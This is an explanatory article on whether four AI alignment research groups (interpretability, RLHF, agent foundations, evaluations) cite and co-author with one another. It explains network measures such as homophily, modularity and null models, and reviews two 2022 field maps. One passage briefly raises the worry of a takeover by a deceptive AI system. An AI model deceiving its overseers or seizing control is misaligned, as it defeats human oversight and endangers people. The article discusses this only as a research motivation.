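# Citation and collaboration among AI alignment research communities since 2016

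## The four research groups and the claim that they are fragmented

AI alignment research studies how to build AI systems that do what people want them to do, including systems far more capable than present ones. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces the noun phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016, in writing about the risks of very advanced AI. In the same year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave the field something like a shared agenda by setting out five technical problems that ordinary machine-learning researchers could work on. This makes 2016 a sensible year from which to count citations and collaborations. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) found fewer than 20 articles a year around 2017 and more than 400 by 2022 on the preprint server arXiv and the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion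 site where much of the field publishes.

Four research groups have done much of the technical work on AI alignment since 2016. They study interpretability, reinforcement learning from human feedback, agent foundations and evaluations. People often complain that the groups neither cite nor work with one another.

### What each group does

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a trained model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this is necessary because the designers of a neural network specify how it learns but not what it learns. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so in a typical project the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's internal activity as a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. They look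 up which texts activate a feature most strongly and guess what it stands for. Then they turn the feature up or down to see whether the model's output changes as they expected. By mid-2024 researchers could extract features this way from models with billions of parameters. People who aim to reverse-engineer a network's computations call their work mechanistic interpretability. Interpretability researchers usually work at AI companies, nonprofits and universities; Barez and colleagues come from Oxford, Tel Aviv University, Anthropic and the open research group EleutherAI, among many other places.

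Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) deals with behaviour that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. The standard example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI described in 2022. OpenAI paid people to write good answers to sample prompts and trained a model to imitate them. People then ranked several of its answers to the same prompt, a second model learned to predict those rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusted the first model towards answers that the second scored highly. The InstructGPT researchers called earlier language models "not aligned with their users" because they could produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text. Large AI developers employ most of the people who do RLHF at scale, but the group also has academic roots. In the cluster of articles that Kirchner and colleagues labelled "agent alignment", which covers systems trained by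 reinforcement learning in general, the four most prolific authors were all professors at Berkeley.

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on goal-directed agents. Its questions include how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, and what would keep its goals intact if it rewrote its own code. A typical example is *Embedded Agency*, a 2018 series by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Textbook decision theory places the agent outside its environment, like someone playing a video game. Demski and Garrabrant asked what changes when the agent is part of the world, too small to hold a full model of it and able to alter itself. Much of the field's output consists of definitions. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a wiki page by the small agent foundations group Dovetail, describes many of the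 group's research problems in terms of "deconfusion".

There are few paid jobs in this kind of theory. In the forum post *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment*, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (2026) listed everyone they knew of who worked directly on aligning superintelligent AI. Their list consisted of the Alignment Research Center (a theory nonprofit), a newly announced organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered people working at universities or independently.

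Evaluations researchers test models for dangerous capabilities or unwanted behaviour, usually without looking inside them. They might give a model software tasks that take a skilled person minutes to days, and record how long a task it can finish unaided. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), an annual inventory of the field, lists 13 papers on this kind of autonomy, 6 on knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons, 11 on whether models understand their own states and situation, and 34 on capabilities more generally. AI companies, independent testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, and government institutes all do this work.

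### The charge of fragmentation

Some versions of the complaint are stronger than others. The 2023 edition of the same inventory, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, called alignment an "uncoordinated and only-partially paradigmatic field". Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, wrote of "fragmentation" between researchers worried about future catastrophe and researchers worried about present social harm, which is a wider split than any among the four groups. According to Barez and colleagues, interpretability researchers who studied language models and those who studied image models long worked on related questions as if in separate fields, but increasingly gathered under one name.

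The most ambitious version of the claim uses the term "paradigm" from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn meant the theory, methods and model solutions that scientists in a mature field take for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* describes the "pre-paradigm" period that he thought came earlier, when competing schools differ over procedures, theories and even metaphysics, and spend much of their energy arguing about fundamentals. The period ends when one school solves the shared problems so impressively that followers of the other schools join it.

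John Wentworth (2021), in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, gave a full argument that alignment is in this state. He argued that alignment is largely a future problem about technology nobody has invented yet, so researchers lack the right concepts as well as the answers, and finding those concepts is a central part of the job. In his view, people already committed to senior researchers' strategies are badly placed to find them, so newcomers should work out their own agendas. Wentworth worked this way himself. He lived on grants, answered to no one's research plan, and posted most of his results on the forum LessWrong. He acknowledged that this approach takes extra work, quoting Kuhn on optics before Newton, when every writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and addressed the rival schools as much as nature. Alignment researchers likewise have to spend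 a lot of effort explaining why the problem should look the way they see it.

On this argument, fragmentation is partly deliberate. If nobody knows which approach is right, having a dozen people each try a different one may be better than having them all try the same one. Kirchner and colleagues also thought the field's exploratory state might be a strength. Many others have used the label. Dovetail applies it to agent foundations and to alignment generally, and *Disagreements about alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that the phrase comes up often and implies that a clear paradigm will one day arrive.

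### The case that specialisation is normal

The opposite view can also draw on Kuhn's later thinking about how sciences divide, which Politi reconstructs in *Scientific Revolutions, Specialization and the Discovery of the Structure of DNA*. Specialities multiply as science grows. Some split off from a parent discipline, while others form where two disciplines overlap, as molecular biology did. A field of the second kind seldom merges back into either parent, though observers tend to welcome it as a reunification of the sciences. It acquires its own journals, its own society, and perhaps its own departments. Kuhn approved of this because specialists need some isolation from their neighbours' problems to concentrate on a narrow domain and make progress. The merger that Barez and colleagues describe in interpretability could easily produce another separate speciality in the same way.

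Kuhn's two accounts lead to different expectations about citations. Pre-paradigm schools quarrel over the same ground, so one would expect them to read and answer each other a good deal; Wentworth tells newcomers to read widely in other people's approaches for just this reason. Mature specialities can leave each other alone. A citation map with thick walls between the four groups would therefore fit specialisation at least as well as it fits the pre-paradigmatic diagnosis. (Rival schools that simply ignored one another would produce the same map, so the inference is weak without some knowledge of what the papers contain.)

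It also helps to consider each group separately. Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argued that mechanistic interpretability has had a paradigm from the start, inherited from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of brain-like networks. It took from them the idea that networks represent things, with each representation spread over many neurons, and the practice of disabling a part to see what it does. Sharkey allowed that mechanistic interpretability could fairly be called pre-paradigmatic if it is treated as a branch of machine learning, since it has had to fight for recognition and for an agreed set of facts. An inherited paradigm may also be a poor one. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* describes a thought experiment in which researchers apply such methods to a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely. Disabling its parts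 one by one fails to reveal how it works.

"Pre-paradigmatic" probably describes one or two of the four groups fairly well, but the field as a whole only loosely. It fits agent foundations best, and the people who use the term are agent foundations researchers themselves. RLHF looks like the most settled of the four, with a standard recipe and a model solution that others copy and improve.

The specialisation defence also has a weakness. Specialities can safely ignore each other when their aims are compatible, but Jha and colleagues argue that aims within alignment sometimes conflict. A researcher who wants models to do their tasks reliably will welcome any method that reduces hallucination, but one who fears a takeover by a deceptive system may object because the same method makes the system more competent. Jha and colleagues compare three ideals of alignment rather than the four groups,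 but the groups lean towards different ideals. Jha and colleagues place InstructGPT under task reliability, while agent foundations grew out of worry about takeover.

### Four claims under one word

"Fragmented" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that tests it | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The groups study different topics | Text clustering, which sorts papers by how similar their wording is | Papers with similar wording may use opposed methods |
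| The groups do not cite each other | Citation networks, which link each paper to the papers it cites | A citation may be a courtesy or an attack |
| The groups do not write together | Co-authorship networks, which link people who share a paper | Advice, shared code and conversation leave no trace |
| The groups do not share venues and employers | Counts of conferences, journals, forums and author affiliations | Colleagues in one building may never read each other |

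The claim about topics is close to true by definition. People sort researchers into these groups by the questions they ask, so a clustering program that separates papers on decision theory from papers on reward models does little more than confirm that sorting. Even then, Kirchner and colleagues warn that similar text does not imply a similar method or research agenda. The other separations need not follow the topics, so whether they do is a more interesting question. Two teams at the same company can cite none of each other's work, and an evaluator can rely on interpretability papers for years without writing one.

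Citations are the most tempting evidence because they are plentiful and public. Kuhn proposed using citation links to find the boundaries of scientific communities. The philosopher Alan Musgrave objected in 1971 that scientists cite people outside their own community for many reasons. Politi thinks the objection is correct but too harsh on a method that was then new. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of papers on AI safety and AI ethics, gives a recent example. Even when papers referred to the other field, they most often failed to engage with it. Jha and colleagues accept citation data as evidence that insular communities exist, but deny that such data can show whether the communities' aims are in tension.

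Co-authorship is stronger evidence of contact than citation, since people usually know their co-authors, but long author lists make it somewhat less reliable. The survey by Barez and colleagues has 27 authors, so it alone adds 351 links to a network that joins every pair of co-authors. Some of those links are between people who may hardly have corresponded.

### Where the borders blur

All four claims depend on assigning researchers to groups, which is often impossible. When Kirchner and colleagues used a program to divide the literature into five clusters, Stuart Armstrong was among the five most prolific authors in four of them, and Paul Christiano in two. They chose the number of clusters partly by judgment, and they note that the field has no universally accepted division into subfields.

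Some organisations also span more than one research group. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is an interpretability paper, but its authors include several people from Apollo Research and one from METR, both of which are best known for evaluations. Other authors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as alignment. Nguyen and Barnett put capability evaluations among the "indirect" work that most of the safety community does. In the replies, one researcher thought a few hundred people were doing direct alignment work. Another wondered why the list included the Alignment Research Center, whose theory they described as an ambitious and speculative form of interpretability, but left out people who build on existing interpretability methods. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Nobody's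 on the ball on AGI alignment*, would class evaluations as governance rather than technical alignment, because they gain time without solving the problem.

Aschenbrenner was writing about Christiano, whose career shows how much a study's results can depend on which group it assigns a researcher to. Christiano co-wrote early work on RLHF, led OpenAI's alignment team, and then founded the Alignment Research Center, which pursued mathematical theory and for a time also ran evaluations. A paper he writes with an evaluator counts as collaboration between two groups if the study assigns him to RLHF, but as collaboration within one group if it assigns him to evaluations.

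## How citation and collaboration networks are measured

To map a field as a network, researchers choose a set of papers, work out which names belong to the same person, draw links between papers or authors, decide how much each link counts, look for clusters, and compare the results with what they would expect by chance. Several of these choices can change the results by ten or twenty percentage points.

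Homophily is the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. In an invented example, Ann, Ben and Cal work on interpretability, and Dan, Eve and Fay work on evaluations. Each person has written with both others in their group, and Cal and Dan have also written together. Six of the seven links are within a group, so homophily is 85.7%, which makes the field look badly divided.

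### Choosing the papers and matching the names

Researchers can define a corpus with a repeatable rule. *Two Decades of Network Science as seen through the co-authorship network* (2019) counted as a network scientist anyone with a paper that cited at least one of three founding papers, which gave 52,406 authors and 329,181 links. The rule suits a field with agreed founders. It would work poorly for testing whether alignment research is fragmented, because that test needs to include people who work on the same problems without citing the chosen papers, and the rule excludes them.

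Roytburg and Miller built the corpus for *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* from conference proceedings. They left out preprints partly because finding the relevant ones would have meant following links from paper to paper, which selects papers that are already connected. The corpus therefore misses alignment research published in forum posts, including much of the work on agent foundations.

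A network built from an incomplete corpus tends to look fragmented. In *Who is the best connected scientist?* (2001), the physicist Newman built co-authorship networks for physics, biomedicine and computer science, using papers from 1995 to 1999. He measured each network's giant component, the largest group of people who are all linked through chains of co-authors. It held 80 to 90% of authors in most of the networks, but only 57% in computer science. Newman suspected that the low figure was due to gaps in the computer science database, which took preprints from about 160 participating institutions and missed most other institutions.

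Identifying researchers by name can count one person as two, or two people as one. One researcher may sign as both F. L. Wright and Francis Wright, while two American mathematicians share the name Norman Lloyd Johnson. Newman therefore built every network twice. Matching people by surname and first initial, which tends to merge different people, gave 1.09 million biomedical authors. Matching them by surname and all initials, which tends to split one person into two, gave 1.52 million, but still credited one T. Suzuki with 1,697 papers in five years, nearly one a day. In computer science, the giant component contained 61% of authors with first-initial matching and 53% with all-initials matching. For a study of fragmentation, merging is probably the worse mistake, because it creates a false link between specialities when two people with the same name work in different ones.

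### Drawing and weighting the links

A citation network has an arrow for each reference, and a co-authorship network has a link for each pair of authors on a paper. A paper with n authors adds n(n−1)/2 links, so two authors add one link and 60 authors add 1,770.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 two-author papers, each by a different pair, and half of them link authors from different groups. Homophily is 50%. Adding a single paper by 60 interpretability researchers who have never written together raises homophily to 82%.

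Newman's remedy was to assume that authors divide their time equally among their co-authors. Each pair on a paper with n authors gets a weight of 1/(n−1), and the weights add up when the same two people write several papers:

w(i, j) = Σ 1/(n−1), summed over the papers that i and j wrote together

Newman weights each paper two people share by 1/(n−1), where n is its number of authors. In his example, two people have three joint papers, with four, two and three authors, so their link weighs 1/3 + 1 + 1/2 = 11/6. Each co-authored paper adds exactly 1 to an author's total weight, so a longer author list doesn't raise anyone's total. A co-authorship map of 200 AI safety papers uses 1/√(n−1) instead, which corrects much less for long author lists.

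| Weight of each pair | Total weight of the 60-author paper | Homophily after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,770 | 82% |
| 1/√(n−1) | about 230 | 59% |
| 1/(n−1) | 30 | 51% |

Even with Newman's weights, the long paper counts as much as 30 two-author papers.

Weighting also changes who looks well connected. In Newman's unweighted physics network, experimentalists were closest on average to everyone else, because they work in large teams. Once he weighted the links, D. Youm, who had only three co-authors, ranked fifth among about eight thousand high-energy theorists.

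Long author lists can also hide collaboration between groups, and no choice of weights fixes this. If 59 interpretability researchers and one evaluator write a paper, 1,711 of its 1,770 author pairs are within interpretability, so the network counts a mixed paper as 97% homophily. Laber and Klein (2026), in *A Guide to Higher-Order Homophily*, point out that a collaboration of three or more people need not be entirely within or between groups. They survey measures that treat each paper as a unit, rather than splitting it into pairs, and count how many of its authors come from each group.

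*Combinatorial Characterizations and Impossibilities for Higher-order Homophily* (Veldt, Benson and Kleinberg, 2021) measures homophily against a random baseline, which takes an author from one group and fills the remaining places on the paper at random from everyone else. The paper applied this method to gender in computer science and found that two people of the same gender wrote papers together more often than chance would predict. A single figure for all pairs also showed some homophily, but it hid differences between how men and women collaborated.

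The method gives a different picture of the six authors if each triangle comes from one three-author paper. Two of the three papers then stay inside one group, so homophily is 67% by papers, 75% by Newman's weights and 85.7% by simple links. With random partners, a three-author paper would stay inside one group 10% of the time and a two-author paper 40% of the time. Both three-author papers stay inside one group, well above the random rate, while the only two-author paper crosses between groups. In Laber and Klein's worked example, mixing also changes with the size of the collaboration.

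### Finding and scoring clusters

Some researchers sort people into groups beforehand, by keyword or employer. Others use an algorithm that finds groups from the links alone. *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* (Newman and Girvan, 2004) describes one that repeatedly removes the link used by the largest number of shortest paths between people. In a network of two triangles joined only by a link between Cal and Dan, all nine shortest paths between the triangles use that link, and no other link carries more than four paths. The algorithm cuts the link between Cal and Dan first, which separates the two groups.

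The algorithm will divide anything, including a random network with no real groups in it, so Newman and Girvan needed a score for how good a division is. Homophily alone will not do, because putting everyone in a single group scores 100%. Their score, modularity, subtracts the homophily that chance would produce:

Q = Σ (e − a²), summed over the groups

Here e is the share of all links that fall inside a group, and a is the share of link ends that belong to its members, with each link having two ends. Each group of three has seven of the fourteen ends. If the ends were paired at random, 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% of links would fall inside a group. The actual share is 0.857, so modularity is 0.857 − 0.5 = 0.357.

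Newman and Girvan thought that networks with strong clusters typically have a modularity between 0.3 and 0.7, but such benchmarks don't transfer well between networks. *Community Structure in Graphs* (2007) points out that modularity is higher in larger networks with the same kind of structure. A division into two groups with equal shares of the links can't have a modularity above 0.5, even if no link joins them.

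Assortativity deals with that ceiling. As *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) explains, it is modularity divided by its largest possible value:

r = Σ (e − a²) / (1 − Σ a²)

For the six authors this gives 0.357/0.5 = 0.714. A value of 0 means random mixing, and 1 means no link crosses between groups. For comparison, Newman's *Mixing patterns in networks* reports 0.586 for American college football, where teams play mostly within their own conferences.

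Assortativity can understate people's preference for their own group when groups differ in size. Karimi and Oliveira (2022), in *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*, generated random networks in which both groups had the same strong preference for their own members. Assortativity was 0.6 when the groups were equal in size, but fell towards zero as one group shrank, even though the preference had not changed. They found the same effect in real data on computer scientists. Assortativity by gender rose to 0.10 between 1980 and 2010, as women went from 11% to 21% of authors, but a version adjusted for group size stayed at about 0.15.

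They also showed that opposite tendencies can cancel out in a single number. Assortativity can be zero when a minority strongly prefers its own members and the majority equally strongly prefers the minority. Both objections matter for alignment, because agent foundations is small and might well cite the larger groups more than they cite it. A table showing how often each group links to each other group would be more informative than one coefficient.

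### Comparing the result with chance

A high homophily figure means little without a comparison to the figure expected by chance. Random mixing puts 25% of links within groups when four groups have equal shares of the links, 50% when two groups do, and 82% when one group has 90% of the link ends and the other has 10%. In the last case, a field with no divisions would look extremely insular.

A null model is a randomised version of the network, used as a baseline. *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea to 1938, when Moreno and Jennings asked 26 girls at a New York training school whom they wanted to eat with. Moreno and Jennings compared the answers with seven networks they had randomised by hand.

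A label-shuffle null keeps every link in place and assigns the group labels at random. There are 20 ways to label three of the six authors as interpretability and the other three as evaluations. The real arrangement and the one with the two labels swapped each have six internal links, while the other 18 have only two or three. Average homophily across all 20 is 40%. Two of the 20 arrangements reach the observed 85.7%, so the probability of getting that result by chance is 10%. With only six people, even a perfect division between the groups would not rule out chance by the usual 5% standard.

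A degree-preserving null model keeps the labels and each author's number of links but changes who links to whom. A program picks two links, say Ann–Ben and Eve–Fay, swaps partners to get Ann–Eve and Ben–Fay, and repeats this many times. Because prolific authors keep the same number of links, the test shows whether their productivity alone could explain the pattern. For the six authors, 54 networks preserve these numbers without self-links or duplicate links. Homophily averages 40.2% across these networks, and only the original has six internal links.

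This is well below the 50% in the modularity calculation, because that formula in effect allows authors to collaborate with themselves. The gap is often negligible in large, sparse networks, but not always. Fosdick and colleagues examined 9,072 researchers in computational geometry to see whether people with many collaborations tended to work with each other. Under the most common null model, they appeared to do this much more than chance would predict. The evidence was much weaker under the model that Fosdick and colleagues considered correct, which allowed repeated collaborations but no self-links. When they also allowed self-links, the tendency seemed slightly reversed.

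Roytburg and Miller found 83.1% homophily between AI safety and AI ethics, and the result passed both a label-shuffle test and a degree-preserving test. Chance and productivity therefore can't fully explain it, but the labelling method may still contribute. They labelled each author by the keywords in that author's papers, so co-authors share some of the evidence for their labels. This raises homophily even if nobody prefers their own group. Neither test corrects for this, because shuffling labels and rewiring links both break the connection between a paper and its authors' labels. They excluded people with only one paper, which should reduce the problem. Labels from an independent source, such as an author's earlier work, would be safer.

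### Measuring who connects the groups

Researchers usually look for bridges with betweenness centrality, the share of shortest paths that run through a person. Newman, in *A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks*, follows the sociologist Linton Freeman's definition. For a person i:

B(i) = Σ (shortest paths from s to t through i ÷ all shortest paths from s to t) ÷ number of pairs

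The sum runs over every pair of people s and t. Leaving Cal out, the other five authors form ten pairs. Six of these pairs match Ann or Ben with someone on the other side of the divide, and all six shortest paths go through Cal. Cal's betweenness is therefore 6/10, and Dan's is the same. The other four authors score zero. Some researchers also count the two ends of each path, which raises Cal's score to 11/15 and everyone else's to at least a third. Scores from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

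Betweenness is very sensitive to missing papers. If Ben and Eve had also written a paper together, Cal's score would be 2/10 instead of 6/10, so a corpus that omitted that paper would triple Cal's score.

Newman's main objection to counting only shortest paths is that news and ideas seldom take the shortest route. Such a count ignores a person who lies on a slightly longer route, so he proposed an alternative that follows messages moving at random through the network. His earlier work on physicists also suggests some caution about claims that a few people hold a field together. On average, 64% of the shortest paths to a physicist went through one of that person's collaborators, and another 17% went through the next. Heavy reliance on a few connectors is normal in science, so it is a sign of fragmentation only if it exceeds the level in a comparable network.

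### What citations and co-authorship can show

Citations roughly record the use of ideas, and they have a direction. A citation network can show whether evaluators cite interpretability papers without being cited back, whereas a co-authorship link is always mutual. Citations can also connect people who worked decades apart. However, recent papers have had little time to be cited, which is a problem in a field where much of the literature is new. Researchers also often ignore the direction of citations, and Newman and Girvan found that clustering usually worked better without it.

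Roytburg and Miller chose to measure co-authorship, which they accept reflects social and institutional separation and may miss exchanges of ideas. Newman's data include a case where co-authorship alone overstates the distance between two researchers. Duncan Watts and László Barabási both studied social networks and knew each other and each other's work well, but the shortest chain of co-authors between them went through a paper outside their field, on spin glasses, a kind of disordered magnet.

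Citation and collaboration networks cannot substitute for each other. Two groups that cite each other heavily are not isolated, even if they never write papers together. They may simply have different employers or skills. The case for calling two groups isolated is much stronger when they neither cite each other nor write together.

### When missing citations look like fragmentation

In *Reconnecting Fragmented Citation Networks with Semantic Augmentation*, Vu, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) argue that experts choose references carefully, so citations in aggregate are a good guide to a field's structure even if individual ones are flawed. However, they worry that many citations are missing from the network.

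One study took 662,369 papers on mathematics and operations research from the Web of Science, a large index of academic publications, and ran a clustering algorithm on the 4.15 million citations among them. Of the 33 clusters it produced, two corresponded to the two disciplines and contained almost all the papers, while the other 31 had between 8 and 148 papers each. These small clusters looked isolated largely because the data left out their connections. Their papers had 15,559 references, of which only 17% ended up in the network. About two thirds of the references pointed to works in the index, but most of those works were published before 2000, when the corpus began.

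Vu and colleagues then used a language model to compare titles and abstracts, and linked each paper in the small clusters to the papers most similar to it. With 10 new links per paper, the number of clusters fell from 33 to 9. With 100 it fell to 6, and with 1,000 only the two disciplines remained.

The warning is sound, and it probably applies more to alignment research than to mathematics. An index that covers journals and conferences but not the Alignment Forum will miss many of the references in agent foundations before analysis begins.

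The repair is less convincing. The 31 small clusters contained 854 papers in total, about 0.1% of the corpus, so going from 33 clusters to 2 changed little, and the large division between the disciplines remained. Adding links between similar papers also assumes that those papers belong together. That may be reasonable for a library catalogue, but not for studying whether alignment groups ignore each other's relevant work, because two groups that wrote about the same problem and never cited each other could appear as a single cluster.

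## Maps of the field drawn from texts and citations

Two teams published maps of this research in 2022. Kirchner and colleagues collected what alignment researchers had written and sorted it by its wording. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya looked for safety research in a citation map of all science. Neither map uses the four groups as categories. Both predate ChatGPT and most research on evaluations, so they mainly show the field's early structure.

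### Forum posts and preprints sorted by wording

Kirchner and colleagues gathered blogs, books, wikis, newsletters and interview transcripts, but mapped only 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 preprints from arXiv. They thought this would introduce little bias, because writers often repost or announce their blog posts and reports on the forum.

The researchers first joined each article's title to its abstract, or to its first two to five paragraphs if it was a forum post without an abstract. They then used SPECTER, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, to convert this text into a list of 768 numbers. Documents on similar subjects get similar lists. SPECTER's designers trained it on citations between scientific papers, so that a paper's list would be similar to those of the papers it cites. The map therefore partly reflects which kinds of papers tend to cite each other,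 although the researchers did not give SPECTER the alignment articles' reference lists.

A program called UMAP then reduced the 768 dimensions to a flat map. It finds each article's nearest neighbours in the full space (250 in this case) and arranges the articles so that neighbours stay close together. The map became unstable with fewer than 40 neighbours. UMAP preserves neighbourhoods much better than long distances, so a wide gap between two regions of the map does not mean that their subjects are equally far apart.

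Finally, they divided the articles into five clusters with the k-means algorithm. It starts with five centre points, assigns every article to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its articles, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. They ran it on all 768 numbers for each article, not on the two-dimensional map. One of the researchers explained this in the replies to the team's forum summary, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*. They then named the clusters by skimming articles and checking who had written the most in each one.

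| Cluster | Articles | Subject | Most prolific authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Formal and conceptual groundwork | Stuart Armstrong (154), Scott Garrabrant (95), Abram Demski (94) |
| Value alignment | 670 | Learning human preferences and stopping systems from acting against them | Stuart Armstrong (54), Steven Byrnes (32), Paul Christiano (29) |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | Jacob Steinhardt (20), Dan Hendrycks (17), Evan Hubinger (14) |
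| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment | Sergey Levine (55), Pieter Abbeel (34), Anca Dragan (29) |
| AI governance | 383 | Politics, economics, military affairs and ethics | Daniel Kokotajlo (21), Allan Dafoe (19), G. Worley III (11) |

These cluster sizes add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the 2,845 articles in the two sources. Overlapping topics can't explain the difference, because k-means puts each article in exactly one cluster. Kirchner and colleagues analysed a copy of the forum from 21 March 2022 but released a later copy from 4 June. If 2,138 is the June figure, the March figure was presumably smaller, which makes the difference even larger. They may have also clustered some of the 372 papers in their dataset that were not on arXiv, but including all of those would give 3,217, not 3,201. They do not explain the difference, so the cluster sizes are only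 rough proportions.

The Alignment Forum opened in 2018, so part of the measured growth after 2017 reflects a new place to publish. The number of preprints appeared to fall after 2019 because the team's main bibliography dated from early 2020. To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier to distinguish the 707 alignment preprints from 1,679 other preprints that those papers cited. Given one paper of each kind, it scored the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time. They ran it on arXiv's AI section and accepted the 4,621 papers that scored above a threshold chosen partly by looking at examples. With these included, preprints grew as fast as forum posts. But the classifier added more than six papers for every one in the original collection, so the growth in preprints depends heavily on where they set the threshold.

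### What the five clusters can show

The best-known result from this map is that work on foundations, value alignment and governance appeared mostly on the forum, while the two more applied clusters, agent alignment and tool alignment, appeared mostly on arXiv. Forum posts usually had one or a few authors, whereas some preprints had more than 60, though the forum did not let all users list co-authors until 2019. In their forum summary, the researchers also described foundations research as insular, poorly integrated with applied work and driven by relatively few people.

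The last part of that description holds up well. The five most prolific authors in the foundations cluster had 444 articles between them, or 45% of the cluster, although counting joint articles only once would lower this somewhat. The corresponding figure for tool alignment is 13%. SPECTER's input did not include authors' names, so the fact that different people dominated different clusters is some evidence that the division is real. But people have habits of phrasing as well as topics, and a cluster in which five people wrote almost half the articles may partly reflect their writing styles.

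The five clusters may not reflect real groups in the data, because k-means returns as many clusters as the user requests. Kirchner and colleagues chose the number with the elbow method, which involves plotting the spread that remains within clusters as their number increases and finding the point where the curve flattens. Such a curve can bend even when the data have no groups. If points are spread evenly along a line, two clusters leave 25% of the original spread, measured in squared distances, while three leave 11%, four leave 6% and five leave 4%. An analyst could easily pick three or four clusters from that curve, although every boundary between them would be arbitrary.

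The finding about theory and venue is also partly circular. SPECTER often received an abstract for a preprint and the opening paragraphs of an essay for a forum post. These read differently whatever their subject, and the researchers listed the difference in format as a remaining source of bias. If k-means partly separated essays from abstracts, some clusters would consist mostly of forum posts for that reason alone. The team did not report clustering the posts and preprints separately, which would have been a useful check. The finding is probably still right, since anyone who browsed both sites at the time would have noticed the same thing, but the map supports it less than it seems to.

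Insularity is even harder to establish from this map. When the team added the 4,621 preprints, the new papers filled some of the space between foundations and agent alignment, so part of the apparent isolation came from missing papers. The team redrew the map with these papers but did not rerun k-means, and one member acknowledged that doing so might have changed the clusters slightly. More fundamentally, the map places papers by their wording, which does not establish whether researchers collaborate or work in isolation. A theorist writing about Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, could read and cite a dozen papers on reinforcement learning, and the map would still place that theorist far from the people who wrote them.

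Of the four groups, only agent foundations has a clear counterpart among the five clusters. RLHF seems to be split among several of them, since Christiano, who co-wrote early work on it, ranks among the top authors in both value alignment and tool alignment. Interpretability and evaluations have no cluster of their own. The map supports the view that theoretical work had its own vocabulary by 2022, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the other three groups were separate.

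### Safety research inside a citation map of science

Toner and Acharya worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's Map of Science groups papers into clusters by their citations. The map's sources include arXiv and several large academic indexes, but not the Alignment Forum.

The researchers drew up keywords for three areas of safety research: robustness, interpretability in a broad sense, and reward learning. Robustness research deals with systems that usually work but fail in certain circumstances, such as when someone has deliberately altered the input. In reward learning, a system infers what people want instead of receiving a fixed objective. This is the closest of the three areas to RLHF.

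In 42 clusters, at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were AI papers. Toner and Acharya read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and narrowed the list to 13. They then read random samples of abstracts to estimate how much of each cluster was relevant, and dropped those below 40%. The remaining eight clusters contained 15,197 papers. They also described a ninth cluster, on AI risk, which they had noticed during the search although it did not meet their criteria.

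| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share relevant | Most-cited work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79–96% | Two papers on deliberately misleading inputs (2014 and 2015) |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79–86% | *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014) |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 56–81% | *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2009) |
| AI risk and futures | 1 | 1,268 | 41% | *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) |

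(The range for reward learning is wide partly because the report gives two figures for the same cluster, 81% in the main text and 56% in an appendix. The cluster passes the 40% test either way.)

The three reward-learning clusters all belonged to research on human-robot interaction. Their most-cited works were about robots that copy human demonstrations and about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goal from their behaviour. In interpretability, a paper on image-recognition networks had more than twice as many citations as any other. Toner and Acharya excluded a cluster of 548 papers on language processing, which included some research on how networks represent language, because they judged only about 16% of the cluster relevant. They called that estimate especially tentative because they found it hard to tell which papers were about interpretability.

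*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was written for machine-learning researchers, but five years after it appeared, citations placed it in the ninth cluster rather than in any of the other eight. The ninth cluster also contained Ray Kurzweil's forecast of the singularity, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*. It included a little technical safety research but was mostly general writing about the future of AI.

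This suggests that safety papers clustered by parent discipline more than by a shared safety aim, probably because researchers cite the work whose methods they use. Someone who teaches a robot from demonstrations cites the earlier robotics work they build on, whether or not they worry about superintelligence. Toner and Acharya suspected that most authors in the reward-learning clusters had other motives, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. If so, these papers came from separate fields rather than from a common safety project that later broke up, and outside observers grouped them together because their results looked useful for safety.

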